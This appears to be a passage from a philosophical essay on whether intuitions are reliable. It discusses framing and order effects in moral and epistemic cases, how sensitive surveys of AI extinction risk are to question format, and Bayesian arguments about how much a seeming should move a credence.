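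David Mandel suggests that people may understand "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading the descriptions are not equivalent, and it makes sense to prefer the certain outcome in the first and the gamble in the second. In reply, Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that they gave each participant a second, very similar problem with the opposite description. In that problem, 60 per cent chose the gamble when the text mentioned deaths and 56 per cent when it mentioned people saved. If the two descriptions differed in meaning, the gap should have stayed as wide as in the first problem.

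The gap between the two wordings nearly disappeared among people who had just answered the question in the other form. Asking oneself a question both ways may therefore reduce the effect of wording, although these participants may only have been trying to be consistent with their previous answer.

People's judgments about Gettier cases depend heavily on the story used. Machery and colleagues randomly assigned 298 Americans to read about either Paul and the hospital or Wanda and the clock. 76 per cent denied that Paul knew where his wife was, but only 35 per cent denied that Wanda knew the time. In another experiment with 303 people, the figures were 74 and 43 per cent. Machery and colleagues call this a framing effect, because both stories describe a belief that is justified but true only by luck. They conclude that people should suspend judgment about whether characters in Gettier cases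 have knowledge.

This conclusion depends on the two stories differing only in irrelevant ways. Paul relies on what someone told him and Wanda on what she saw, and Machery and colleagues mention that people may consider knowledge from testimony easier to undermine. If that view is reasonable, the two answers might both be correct. The size of the gap also depends on the question. When participants could say that the character only felt as if they knew, the gap fell to 22 points in the first of these experiments and 11 in the second. The comparison is weaker evidence of unreliability than the disease problem is, because only the wording changes in the disease problem.

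The same experiments also tested the effect of order. Some participants read about Emma, who reasonably but wrongly believes that a fake stone is a diamond, before reading about Paul or Wanda. Of these, 50 per cent denied knowledge in the Gettier case, compared with 62 per cent otherwise. Machery and colleagues suggest that Emma's story makes people think of truth as what matters most for knowledge, and Paul's and Wanda's beliefs are true. Reading first about someone who plainly did know something made no difference. The p-values for the effect of Emma's story were 0.041 and 0.046. This evidence is hardly stronger than what Swain and her colleagues had for Truetemp, so it would be unwise to rely on the effect until others have reproduced it.

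Demaree-Cotton estimates that, on average, about 80 per cent of moral judgments stay the same when the framing changes. Judgments about diverting the trolley are a little more stable than that, shifting by 16 points, and judgments about the disease problem are far less stable. Framing effects in these results range from almost nothing to more than 40 points, so the average alone does not show how much a particular intuition depends on its framing.

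### Professional philosophers

In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that the order in which cases were presented affected philosophers' judgments as much as other people's. Philosophers might have been expected to do better, because they have known the trolley cases for decades and many have also read about Tversky and Kahneman's work. Critics replied that the philosophers in the study might have answered hastily or had no settled opinion.

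In their second study, from 2015, they tried to give expertise the best chance to make a difference. The 497 participants had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates. Half received instructions to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond if someone described the case differently. This half also had to wait at least 15 seconds after reading each case before answering. They took roughly twice as long over the trolley cases as the others did.

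In the disease problem, 79 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the wording mentioned deaths, and 32 per cent chose it when the wording mentioned people saved. This gap of 47 points was, if anything, slightly larger than the gap for other academics. The effects were no smaller among those who had to reflect, already knew about framing, or said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among the 47 philosophers who claimed both expertise and a stable opinion on this subject, the gap was 44 points.

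The results for the trolley cases were similar. Participants rated the agent's action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Across the whole sample, diverting the trolley had an average rating of 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among the specialists in ethics, 26 per cent gave the two trolley cases equal ratings when diverting the trolley came first, and 56 per cent did so when it came second. These figures are rough because there were only 99 specialists, but they give no sign that expertise in ethics reduced the effect.

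In 2012 the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers later accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The figures were 62 and 46 per cent, given earlier as evidence of a genuine ordering effect. This finding did not replicate in 2015, when the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, with no detectable difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that the second study used a different mixture of cases, which may explain the change. For now, there is good evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts on the cases as they read them, but much weaker evidence that it affects the general principles they hold afterwards.

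Schwitzgebel and Cushman still expect the effects to vanish at some level of expertise, but they have not found that level. They do not believe that a philosopher such as Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic papers on the trolley problem, would change her mind because of the order of two examples. Knowing about a bias and trying to allow for it made no measurable difference, which is worrying for Ana and Ben because neither can assume that having read about framing is enough to protect them from it.

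### Stable intuitions that contradict each other

Knobe (2025) argues in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* that researchers once mistakenly grouped the effects of wording with the supposed priming effects of dirty desks and warm cups of coffee, and concluded that almost anything can sway people's judgments. Priming experiments have repeatedly failed to replicate, while framing effects have remained robust, so the two need different explanations.

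His own explanation is that people have several intuitions that cannot all be true. In the disease problem, the certain outcome seems right to him in the version about saving people, and the gamble seems right in the version about deaths. It also seems to him that the right choice cannot differ between the two versions. He has all three intuitions at once, and they persist when he notices the conflict, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. On this account, a framing effect is an extreme form of stability. He adds in his 2021 review that framing effects appear in many cultures.

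This is a plausible account of the disease problem, and it also explains why reflection did so little for the philosophers. If each description reliably produces its own intuition, thinking harder about one description will only produce the same intuition again. At least one of the three intuitions must still be false, but the account affects what a person should do about them. If framing effects were random, people could reduce them by asking themselves the same question many times and averaging the answers. If the effects come from stable intuitions that conflict, people have to notice the conflict and find some other reason to prefer one side. For someone to whom catastrophe seems likely under one description and unlikely under another, the average of the two impressions might be no better than either.

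Some intuitions may avoid the conflict because they fall short of an overall verdict. Philip Stratton-Lake has suggested that framing affects overall verdicts about what is permissible, but should not affect judgments about which facts count for or against an action. For example, the order in which people read two stories seems unlikely to persuade them that a death doesn't matter at all. Andow tested this idea in a series of experiments, reported in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (2019). Two of them, with 199 and 204 people in Britain, varied whether a trolley case was about "you" or about a woman called Abigail, a change that earlier research had found to affect verdicts. The change had no detectable effect on judgments about what counted for or against acting.

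But the judgments were less uniform than Stratton-Lake expected. About a quarter of the participants did not agree that causing a bystander's death counts against an action. In the second experiment, a fifth of the participants gave different answers in two trolley cases when asked whether preventing five deaths counts in favour of acting. Andow concludes only that the burden of proof now lies with those who think framing distorts such judgments.

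Ana could make a similar retreat. She might be more confident that companies' poor understanding of their systems is a reason to expect catastrophe than that catastrophe is likely. Ben might be more confident that people's habit of reacting to visible dangers is a reason to doubt it than that catastrophe is unlikely. Each could accept the other's point, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give each one, and they probably disagree mostly about that.

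The table gives differences in percentage points where researchers counted answers of a given kind.

| Factor | Typical size of effect | Has it held up? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture, Gettier cases | Opposite majorities in 2001, little or no difference later | No | Machery and colleagues |
| Culture, what names refer to | 11 points over all stories | Yes, but smaller than in 2004 and not for every story | Knobe |
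| Reflective style of thinking, free will | 21 points between lowest and highest scorers | Yes, in a large international sample | Knobe |
| Order, Truetemp | Close to zero in replications | No | Knobe |
| Order, diverting the trolley | 16 points, or 1 point on a 7-point scale | Yes, but few other cases show it | Machery and colleagues; Schwitzgebel and Cushman |
| Order, Gettier case after a false belief | 12 points | Uncertain, with weak statistical support | Machery and colleagues |
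| Disgust unrelated to the question | Close to zero after correction | No | Knobe |
| Wording, lives saved or lost | 40 to 47 points | Yes, in many studies and cultures | Schwitzgebel and Cushman |
| Story details, hospital or clock | 31 to 41 points on the simple question | Yes, in two experiments by one team, though the details may be relevant | Machery and colleagues |
| Expertise in philosophy | No clear reduction in order or framing effects | Yes, in both studies | Schwitzgebel and Cushman |

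## How much estimates of AI catastrophe vary with the question

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2 per cent. When the institute later asked the same sample in a different format, the median was 1 in 30 million. Survey questions about AI risk therefore need the same scrutiny as questions about trolleys and diseases.

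### Percentages and odds

The institute ran its survey alongside a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of forecasting on short-term questions, mostly about world politics. The graduates came "largely from the UK and US", according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute. In the original survey they answered in percentages, and their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 5 per cent.

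In the follow-up, participants first read ten examples of events and their probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The estimate for AI was 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2 per cent, or 1 in 50.

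The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which change lowered the estimates. The format may have lowered them because people mostly meet percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where the figures tend to lie between 5 and 95, and "1 in X" in lotteries. Someone who thinks that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might write "1 per cent" on one form and "1 in a million" on the other. The examples may also have lowered the estimates by making an answer in the millions seem normal. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one group the same examples as percentages (0.0003 per cent for lightning), and another group the "1 in X" format with common events, such as a die landing on five. The graduates were also answering for a second time, which may have made them reconsider.

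No one seems to have published a test of the "1 in X" question on AI experts or superforecasters. Their estimates would probably change less than the graduates' did, because many experts already have a figure in mind and superforecasters are used to converting between percentages and odds. The tournament gives some support for this. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with one of the organisers, reports that both groups put the risk of extinction from causes such as asteroids at about 0.004 per cent. Answering in percentages evidently did not stop either group from giving very small numbers when there was a long record to work from. For AI, which has no such record, the experts' median was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent.

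But even a much weaker effect would matter. If the format affected the superforecasters' estimate a thousand times less than the graduates', the superforecasters' estimate would still fall 600-fold, from 0.38 per cent to about 1 in 160,000. Karger says the study "largely papered over" which scale to use and whether to supply examples.

### What AI researchers answer

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and gave each one of three questions about extinction. The most general was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5 per cent. Another was about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was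 10 per cent.

The medians exaggerate the difference between the answers to the two questions. The higher median for the question about control looks like a mistake, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. But 47 per cent of those who answered the general question gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, compared with 51 per cent of those who answered the question about control. Because people like round numbers, this four-point difference was enough to double the median. With 1,321 answers to one question and 661 to the other, a difference of that size could be chance.

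Another question had a clearer effect. Grace and colleagues asked all the researchers to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9 per cent, compared with 16 per cent on the general extinction question. One would expect the five-outcome question to produce the higher mean, since it assumed that very capable machines will arrive and "extremely bad" can include more than extinction. Perhaps people gave less to the worst outcome because they had to leave room for the other four. The median was 5 per cent on both questions, so the difference came mainly from people with high estimates.

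The researchers' answers about extinction were fairly consistent across questions. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance. Answers varied much more between researchers than between questions. On the general question alone, the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. But every version asked for percentages, so the consistency across questions does not show how these researchers would answer if asked for odds.

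The wording made a much larger difference to dates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. An occupation consists of tasks, or is itself a complex task, so machines that could do every task should be able, or almost able, to do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found large gaps, of 75 and 104 years.

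Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains this gap, and they are cautious about calling it a framing effect. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to estimate dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of that job may have reminded them of a real obstacle. If so, the gap is partly what Horne and Livengood call an updating effect, and the experts who were asked about tasks had overlooked the obstacle. The gap has appeared in three surveys over seven years, so it looks more like a conflict between two stable intuitions, as in Knobe's account of framing, than like random error.

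In a second, cleaner comparison of dates, half the researchers gave the number of years until an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, describes the two forms as logically equivalent except that they sample different points on the same curve. Yet the answers differed on every prediction question in that survey. In 2023, researchers who gave years put a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. By comparison, the combined forecast moved only 13 years earlier over the fourteen months between the last two surveys, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

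Both surveys average the estimates from the two forms. This is a sensible convention when there is no reason to prefer either form, but the truth may not lie between the two estimates.

### Differences between countries

In all three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines that can do every task to arrive significantly sooner than those who took it in North America did. This fits Knobe's suggestion about subjects that people discuss openly. The difference is about when such machines will arrive, not how dangerous they will be, but anyone who expects them sooner has a reason to think a catastrophe this century is more likely.

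The two groups may differ because they have different evidence. They may work in different branches of AI, or have watched different industries adopt it. One could test this by comparing researchers from the same branch with similar experience. If the gap remained, where someone studied at the age of twenty would begin to look like a factor irrelevant to the truth, though the comparison would not show which group was mistaken.

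Comparisons between the publics of different countries need more care. People in one country may reasonably worry more about AI than people in another if their jobs are more exposed to it or their government is more likely to misuse it. Extinction would kill everyone, so its probability cannot differ between countries. People in different countries could have different evidence about it, but members of the public rarely have their own evidence about how advanced AI will behave. If estimates of extinction differed greatly between countries, the likelier explanations would be local news, general attitudes to technology, or translation, since words such as "likely" and "risk" could cause the same trouble as the Bengali verb for knowing.

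### An hour of argument

People's estimates can also change when the question stays the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey taken at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the argument with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after.

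People in the survey answered almost the same question as the general one for AI researchers, but were asked to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They chose one of seven ranges. The median answer was 40 to 60 per cent before the event and 60 to 80 per cent after it. Using the midpoint of each range, Kestin and Soares calculate that the mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 chose a higher range and 6 a lower one.

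The change depended on how much people said they already knew. Of the fifteen who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up. People also became more confident on average, especially the newcomers.

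Raising one's estimate after hearing a good argument is reasonable, and most of the newcomers were presumably hearing several of the arguments for the first time. Kestin and Soares think the rise in confidence shows that people really updated their beliefs, since those who raised their estimates also tended to become surer of them. But a persuasive speaker with bad arguments would produce the same pattern. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour with a confident advocate or answering the same questions twice. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with it. Kestin and Soares, who were also the moderator and the speaker, acknowledge both problems. A stronger study would randomly assign people to hear Soares or an equally able sceptic. If each speaker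 moved newcomers a similar amount toward his own view, that would suggest their new estimates depended mainly on which speaker they had heard.

Debate between people with settled opinions has had much less effect. Experts and superforecasters argued for months in the institute's tournament but hardly changed their minds, according to the 80,000 Hours interview. So Ana's and Ben's estimates may be less likely to change than a newcomer's. But if each of them first learned about AI risk from a single persuasive source, they may only be holding on to the result of an evening like the one at Harvard.

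The answer ranges also matter. The lowest was "under 5%", which included both 1 in 25 and 1 in 30 million, and six ranges covered everything above it. Anyone who took the list as a guide to what other people think would have concluded that an estimate of 1% was extreme.

### Agreement between language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general question from the researchers' survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The human researchers' answers to the same question varied five times as much.

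Kauk thinks it unlikely that the models reached their answers independently, which makes this agreement less impressive. Developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes the published surveys, and 18 per cent of the accompanying explanations referred to polls, experts, forecasters or the like. Similarly, a reader who finds the same report in 241 newspapers learns little more than from reading it in one if they all took it from the same news agency.

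If *n* estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, their average is about as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. The average of the 241 models' estimates would therefore be about as accurate as the average of two independent estimates if *r* were 0.5, and hardly more accurate than a single estimate if *r* were 0.9. Nobody knows the real correlation, but the models' shared training data and similar alignment methods give good reason to think it is high.

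Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7 per cent for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13 per cent at the most expensive. These models are usually more capable, so perhaps they draw on better information about AI. But they may also reproduce a more specialised literature in which higher estimates are common, and price is only a rough guide to capability. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, perhaps also because of their training data.

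Kauk used one English prompt, so the narrow range shows only that the models agree when the question stays the same. Their answers might differ if the prompt asked for "1 in X" and mentioned lightning. The same caution applies to agreement among people. If everyone in Ana's circle puts the risk near 60 per cent and everyone in Ben's puts it near 2 per cent, each circle may be repeating a figure that one influential member gave.

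### An unstable intuition or an unstable number

Suppose Ben writes "2 per cent" on one form and "1 in 30 million" on another. His intuition may have changed, so that catastrophe seemed a small but real possibility when he filled in the first form and almost inconceivable when he filled in the second. Or catastrophe may have seemed very unlikely to him both times. If he had no fixed number in mind for "very unlikely", he would have had to take one from whatever the form suggested. In the same way, a person can be sure that a suitcase is heavy but have no idea what it weighs in kilograms.

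In the institute's figures, the graduates' median for extinction by AI was two fifths of their median for extinction from any cause when they answered in percentages, and half when they answered in odds. Both medians were more than half a million times lower in odds, yet the ratio between them hardly changed. We should expect this if people had a fairly steady sense of how AI compares with other dangers but no steady sense of how likely any of them is. The pattern suggests that the format changed the numbers more than the intuition. The evidence is thin, because medians can hide changes in individual answers, and anyone who sees that AI is only one possible cause will give it the smaller figure.

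However, a poor sense of scale cannot explain the 69-year gap between the dates for automation, because both groups of researchers answered in the same units. Thinking about tasks and thinking about occupations probably gave them different impressions of how far away full automation is. At Harvard, the ranges had labels such as "roughly a coin flip" and "more likely than not", so people who chose a higher range also changed their verdict in words. But the survey recorded only what they believed, and some may have accepted an argument without catastrophe seeming any likelier to them.

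Researchers could help separate the two explanations by asking people in both formats whether extinction by AI is more or less likely than, say, their own death in a car accident. If the comparisons stayed the same while the numerical estimates changed, only the estimates would be unstable.

That would be better for intuition, but a serious problem would remain. Under phenomenal conservatism, if it seems to Ben only that catastrophe is very unlikely, he has some reason to believe that, but no reason to prefer 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million. The two figures differ by less than two percentage points, which does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether catastrophe is more likely than not. But as Karger explains to 80,000 Hours, ratios matter when one multiplies a probability by the size of a loss. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 160 million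 expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. A 2 per cent chance could therefore justify enormous precautions where a chance of 1 in 30 million might not justify a new regulation.

The lower figure does not show that estimates of a few per cent are too high, or that they are merely a product of the percentage format. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* gives a sceptic some support, noting that people tend to overestimate the probability of events whose real probability is below a half. But this is a reason to lower an estimate of AI catastrophe only for someone who already knows that its real probability is below a half, and Ana thinks it is higher. The figure of 1 in 30 million also came from a form with its own suggestions. Track records do not favour either format, because events with tiny probabilities almost never happen, whether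 a forecaster put them at 1 per cent or 1 in a million.

Averaging the two estimates doesn't help either. The ordinary average of 2 per cent and 1 in 30 million is about 1 per cent, while the geometric average, which treats ratios evenly, is about 1 in 39,000. Someone who wants a compromise must first choose between these averages, and the intuition is no basis for that choice.

High figures have weaknesses too. In surveys about risks such as breast cancer, suspiciously many people answer "50 per cent" when they can write any number, and the excess disappears when they choose from a list. Some of them apparently mean that they have no idea. A person who says that the chance of AI catastrophe is 50 per cent may therefore be expressing ignorance rather than judging that catastrophe is as likely as not. Ana's 60 per cent might also depend on being asked about catastrophe alone. Among the AI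 researchers, the mean fell from 16 to 9 per cent when the question listed four other outcomes. If Ana's estimate dropped to 30 per cent on such a question, and Ben's dropped to 1 in 30 million after he read about lightning, neither could use intuition to decide which of their own two figures was right.

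## What an intuition can do to a probability

Phenomenal conservatives hold that if something seems true to a person, she has some reason to believe it, but they do not say how much. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences in response to evidence, can turn that reason into a number. Ana first treats "catastrophe seems likely to me" as a fact about herself, like a reading on an instrument. She then estimates the likelihood ratio of her feeling, which is how much more probable this fact is if a catastrophe is coming than if none is.

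### From a feeling to a credence

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. A probability of 5 per cent equals odds of 1 to 19, and the rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose Ana would put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent if she ignored her feeling of alarm, and she is twice as likely to have that feeling if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. Her odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19, a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5 per cent. Now suppose that most new technologies alarm her, so she would probably have had the feeling either way. If the feeling is only 1.2 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming, her probability rises only to 5.9 per cent, and if it is equally likely either way, her probability stays at 5 per cent, however vivid the feeling is.

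Ben's feeling of safety works in the same way. If he also starts at 5 per cent, and his feeling is twice as probable if no catastrophe is coming as it is if one is, his credence in catastrophe falls to 2.6 per cent. A ratio of 1.2 lowers it to 4.2 per cent. If every unfamiliar danger seems remote to him, his credence should not change. A third person who gave each feeling a ratio of 2, and thought that Ana and Ben had formed them independently, would double her odds and then halve them, so her credence would stay the same.

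Because a future catastrophe can't cause a feeling today, the ratio can be above 1 only if something that already exists both makes catastrophe more probable and makes it seem likely to Ana. Carelessness at AI companies might do both. If her feeling comes entirely from films she saw as a child, the ratio is 1.

Anyone who counts the feeling as evidence for a catastrophe must also count its absence as evidence against one. If Ana had a 0.6 chance of feeling this way with a catastrophe coming and a 0.3 chance without one, the feeling has a likelihood ratio of 2. Its absence would have lowered her credence in a catastrophe from 5 to 2.9 per cent.

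Ana and Ben may need much larger ratios than these. If Ana's arguments support a credence of 0.2 but her credence is 0.6, her feeling can account for the difference only if she is six times as likely to have it when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't. If Ben's arguments support 0.1 but his credence is 0.02, he must be about 5.4 times as likely to have his feeling when no catastrophe is coming as when one is.

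Neither of them knows their own ratio. Suppose Ana thinks she is equally likely to be discerning or an alarmist. A discerning person has a 0.8 chance of having the feeling if a catastrophe is coming and a 0.2 chance if not, while an alarmist has a 0.8 chance either way. Averaging across the two types gives a ratio of 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6, which raises her credence in catastrophe from 5 to 7.8 per cent. Her credence that she is an alarmist also rises, from 50 to 78 per cent, because when catastrophe is improbable, alarmists have the feeling much more often than discerning people do.

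If Ben makes the same assumptions about being discerning or complacent, his credence in catastrophe falls to 3.2 per cent, and his credence that he is complacent rises only from 50 to 51 per cent. The difference between them comes entirely from starting at 5 per cent. For someone who started at 95 per cent, a feeling of safety would raise more suspicion than a feeling of danger.

### Counting the same evidence twice

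Suppose Ana reads some arguments with a combined likelihood ratio of 2 and raises her credence in catastrophe from 5 to 9.5 per cent. A year later she has learned nothing new and has forgotten the details, but catastrophe seems likely to her. If the feeling only summarises those arguments and she multiplies by 2 again, she counts the same evidence twice. Her odds become 4 to 19 and her credence about 17 per cent. Counting the evidence a third time, perhaps because she remembers having felt this way for months, would raise her credence to about 30 per cent.

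To avoid this, she needs the ratio for the feeling given the arguments, which is how much more probable the feeling is, in someone who has read what she has read, if a catastrophe is coming than if one is not. If the arguments would have produced the feeling either way, the ratio is 1. If the feeling also reflects something she noticed for herself, the ratio might be 1.2, which would raise her probability from 9.5 to 11.2 per cent.

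Moretti's *The Bayesian Objection* describes a case in which a seeming adds no support for a belief. An almost infallible oracle tells a woman with her eyes closed that the table in front of her will look red, and also how many tables in the room look red without being red. From this she works out how confident to be that the table is red. When she opens her eyes and the table looks red, she has no reason to become more confident, because her estimate already took into account that it would look red.

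If Ana did not adjust her credence when she read the arguments, she may count the feeling once. But she and Ben must also ask where their 5 per cent came from. If Ben chose that figure because catastrophe seemed unlikely to him, and then lowers it to 2.6 per cent for the same reason, he has counted his feeling twice. This mistake is hard to avoid with an unprecedented event, because most starting figures already depend on someone's impression.

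### White's objection

Some philosophers think that probability theory refutes phenomenal conservatism. In *Problems for Dogmatism*, White (2006) argues that an appearance justifies a belief only if the person has independent justification for believing that the appearance is not misleading. He argues against Pryor's dogmatism about perception, but the argument also applies to other kinds of seemings.

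Let *D* be the claim that catastrophe is likely, and *S* the claim that catastrophe seems likely to Ana. Let *M* be the claim that her seeming is misleading, meaning that *S* is true and *D* is false. P(*D* | *S*) is the probability of *D* given *S*.

1. *M* cannot be true unless *S* is, so P(*M* | *S*) = P(*M*) / P(*S*).
2. P(*S*) is at most 1, so P(*M* | *S*) is at least as high as P(*M*).
3. Therefore P(not-*M* | *S*) is no higher than P(not-*M*).
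4. If *D* is true, *M* is false, so P(*D* | *S*) is no higher than P(not-*M* | *S*).
5. Therefore P(*D* | *S*) is no higher than P(not-*M*).

The seeming cannot raise Ana's credence that catastrophe is likely above her earlier credence that she would not have a misleading seeming of this kind. If she had given a probability of 0.3 that catastrophe would both seem likely to her and not be likely, her credence can rise to 0.7 at most.

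In practice it will usually end up well below the limit. Suppose Ana started with these credences:

| | Catastrophe is likely | Catastrophe is not likely |
|---|---|---|
| It seems likely to her | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| It does not seem likely to her | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Her credence that catastrophe is likely was 0.25. Once it seems likely to her, only the top row remains, and her credence rises to 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.4. The likelihood ratio is again 2. But her credence that she does not have a misleading seeming falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The seeming therefore supports both the claim that catastrophe is likely and the claim that she has a misleading seeming.

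The same limit applies to Ben. He can become 98 per cent confident that there will be no catastrophe only if he had already given a probability of at most 0.02 to the possibility that he would feel safe and a catastrophe would still happen.

*Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025), a course handout, describes White's own illustration. While Jack sleeps, someone picks one of three cards at random to decide whether to replace his hands with fakes, leave them alone, or cut them off and leave the stumps. When he wakes with his arms under the sheets, his credence that he does not have fake hands should be 2/3. He lifts his arms and sees what look like hands. This rules out the stumps, so his credence should fall to 1/2.

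The limit is a problem for phenomenal conservatives who think a seeming can justify outright belief on its own. Suppose belief requires a credence above 0.9. Ana's feeling can then justify her in believing that catastrophe is likely only if she was already more than 90 per cent confident that she would not have the feeling misleadingly.

### Replies to White

Nico Silins accepts that people need this earlier justification but denies that their perceptual justification rests on it. Similarly, someone who seems to see a hand must already have justification for believing that a hand is a hand, but their belief that this is a hand does not rest on that truism. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* replies that White's inequality is easiest to explain if the perceptual justification does rest on the earlier justification. Moretti adds that Silins's reply would require people to have default justification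 for denying every way in which they might be misled, which is much harder to establish than justification for a truism. Ana, for example, has no obvious default justification for denying that she is an alarmist.

Moretti prefers to reply that White misrepresents the evidence. White calculates what follows when a person comes to believe "it appears to me that this is a hand". For a phenomenal conservative, the evidence is the appearance itself, whose content is that this *is* a hand. If the hand were fake, that would explain the belief about the appearance but contradict the appearance's content. Moretti therefore thinks that the appearance alone can support the claim that the hand is not fake, even though the belief about the appearance counts against that claim. Miller reaches a similar diagnosis in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, arguing that dogmatism and Bayesianism conflict only if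 one adds a particular hypothesis about how people should respond to experience.

However, as in his argument about scepticism, Moretti thinks that reflection takes this power away, because the belief about the appearance then overrides the appearance itself. In his example, a room contains two red tables and two white ones, and a hidden red light makes one of the white tables look red. A woman who knows this faces a table chosen at random. When she opens her eyes and the table looks red, she at first has enough justification to believe that it is red. Then she reflects that three of the four tables would look red and only two of those are red, and her justification now supports only a credence of 2/3.

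This reply may explain how small children and animals, who don't think about their own experiences, can have justified beliefs about what they see. But it doesn't help Ana or Ben, because anyone who asks whether a feeling about catastrophe is evidence has already noticed the feeling.

Moretti suggests a possible exception for a person who has no basis for any credence that the appearance is misleading. The calculation then cannot begin, so it cannot override the appearance. But the calculation can limit Ana's credence without an exact figure, even if, as she could argue, nobody knows how often catastrophe seems likely when it is not. If the probability of a misleading seeming could reasonably be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, the limit on her credence lies between 0.9 and 0.4, and her uncertainty about where it lies is no reason to ignore it.

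Others revise the Bayesian account of evidence. Kung (2010), in *On having no reason*, rejects the principle that evidence supports a claim only if it raises the claim's probability. Someone who does not know the rules of a card game might spread their credence evenly over the possible outcomes, then learn from the rules that the odds are even. Their credences stay the same, but they now have a reason for them. This is a good point about people who answer "50 per cent" because they have no idea, but it does not help someone who, like Ana, wants a feeling to change a credence, in her case from 0.2 to 0.6.

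The most radical proposal changes the logic. In ordinary probability theory, the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1, so anything that makes *M* more probable must make not-*M* less probable. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, point out that this need not hold in a probability theory based on intuitionistic logic, which does not treat "*A* or not-*A*" as a law. In such a theory, *M* and not-*M* might each have a probability of 1/3, with 1/3 assigned to neither, and learning *S* could then raise both to 1/2. They add that nobody has to accept intuitionistic logic to resist White's argument, because a person who is even slightly unsure whether classical logic is correct can reasonably have credences that behave this way.

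Smith, in *Intuitionistic Probability and the Bayesian Objection to Dogmatism*, replies that general doubts about a law of logic are not enough. To escape the argument, Ana would have to doubt a particular instance of the law: that catastrophe either misleadingly seems likely to her or does not. She would also have to hold that this instance becomes more probable when catastrophe seems likely to her, and to doubt that catastrophe either seems likely to her or doesn't.

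Some philosophers deny that claims about an undecided future are already true or false. If it seems to Ana that a catastrophe *will* happen, this view might give her a reason for the first doubt. But it gives her no reason to doubt whether something seems likely to her now. Smith proves that if she is certain that it either does or does not seem likely to her, White's conclusion follows even in intuitionistic probability theory. This proof appears to defeat Jehle and Weatherson's reply, at least for seemings that are not borderline cases.

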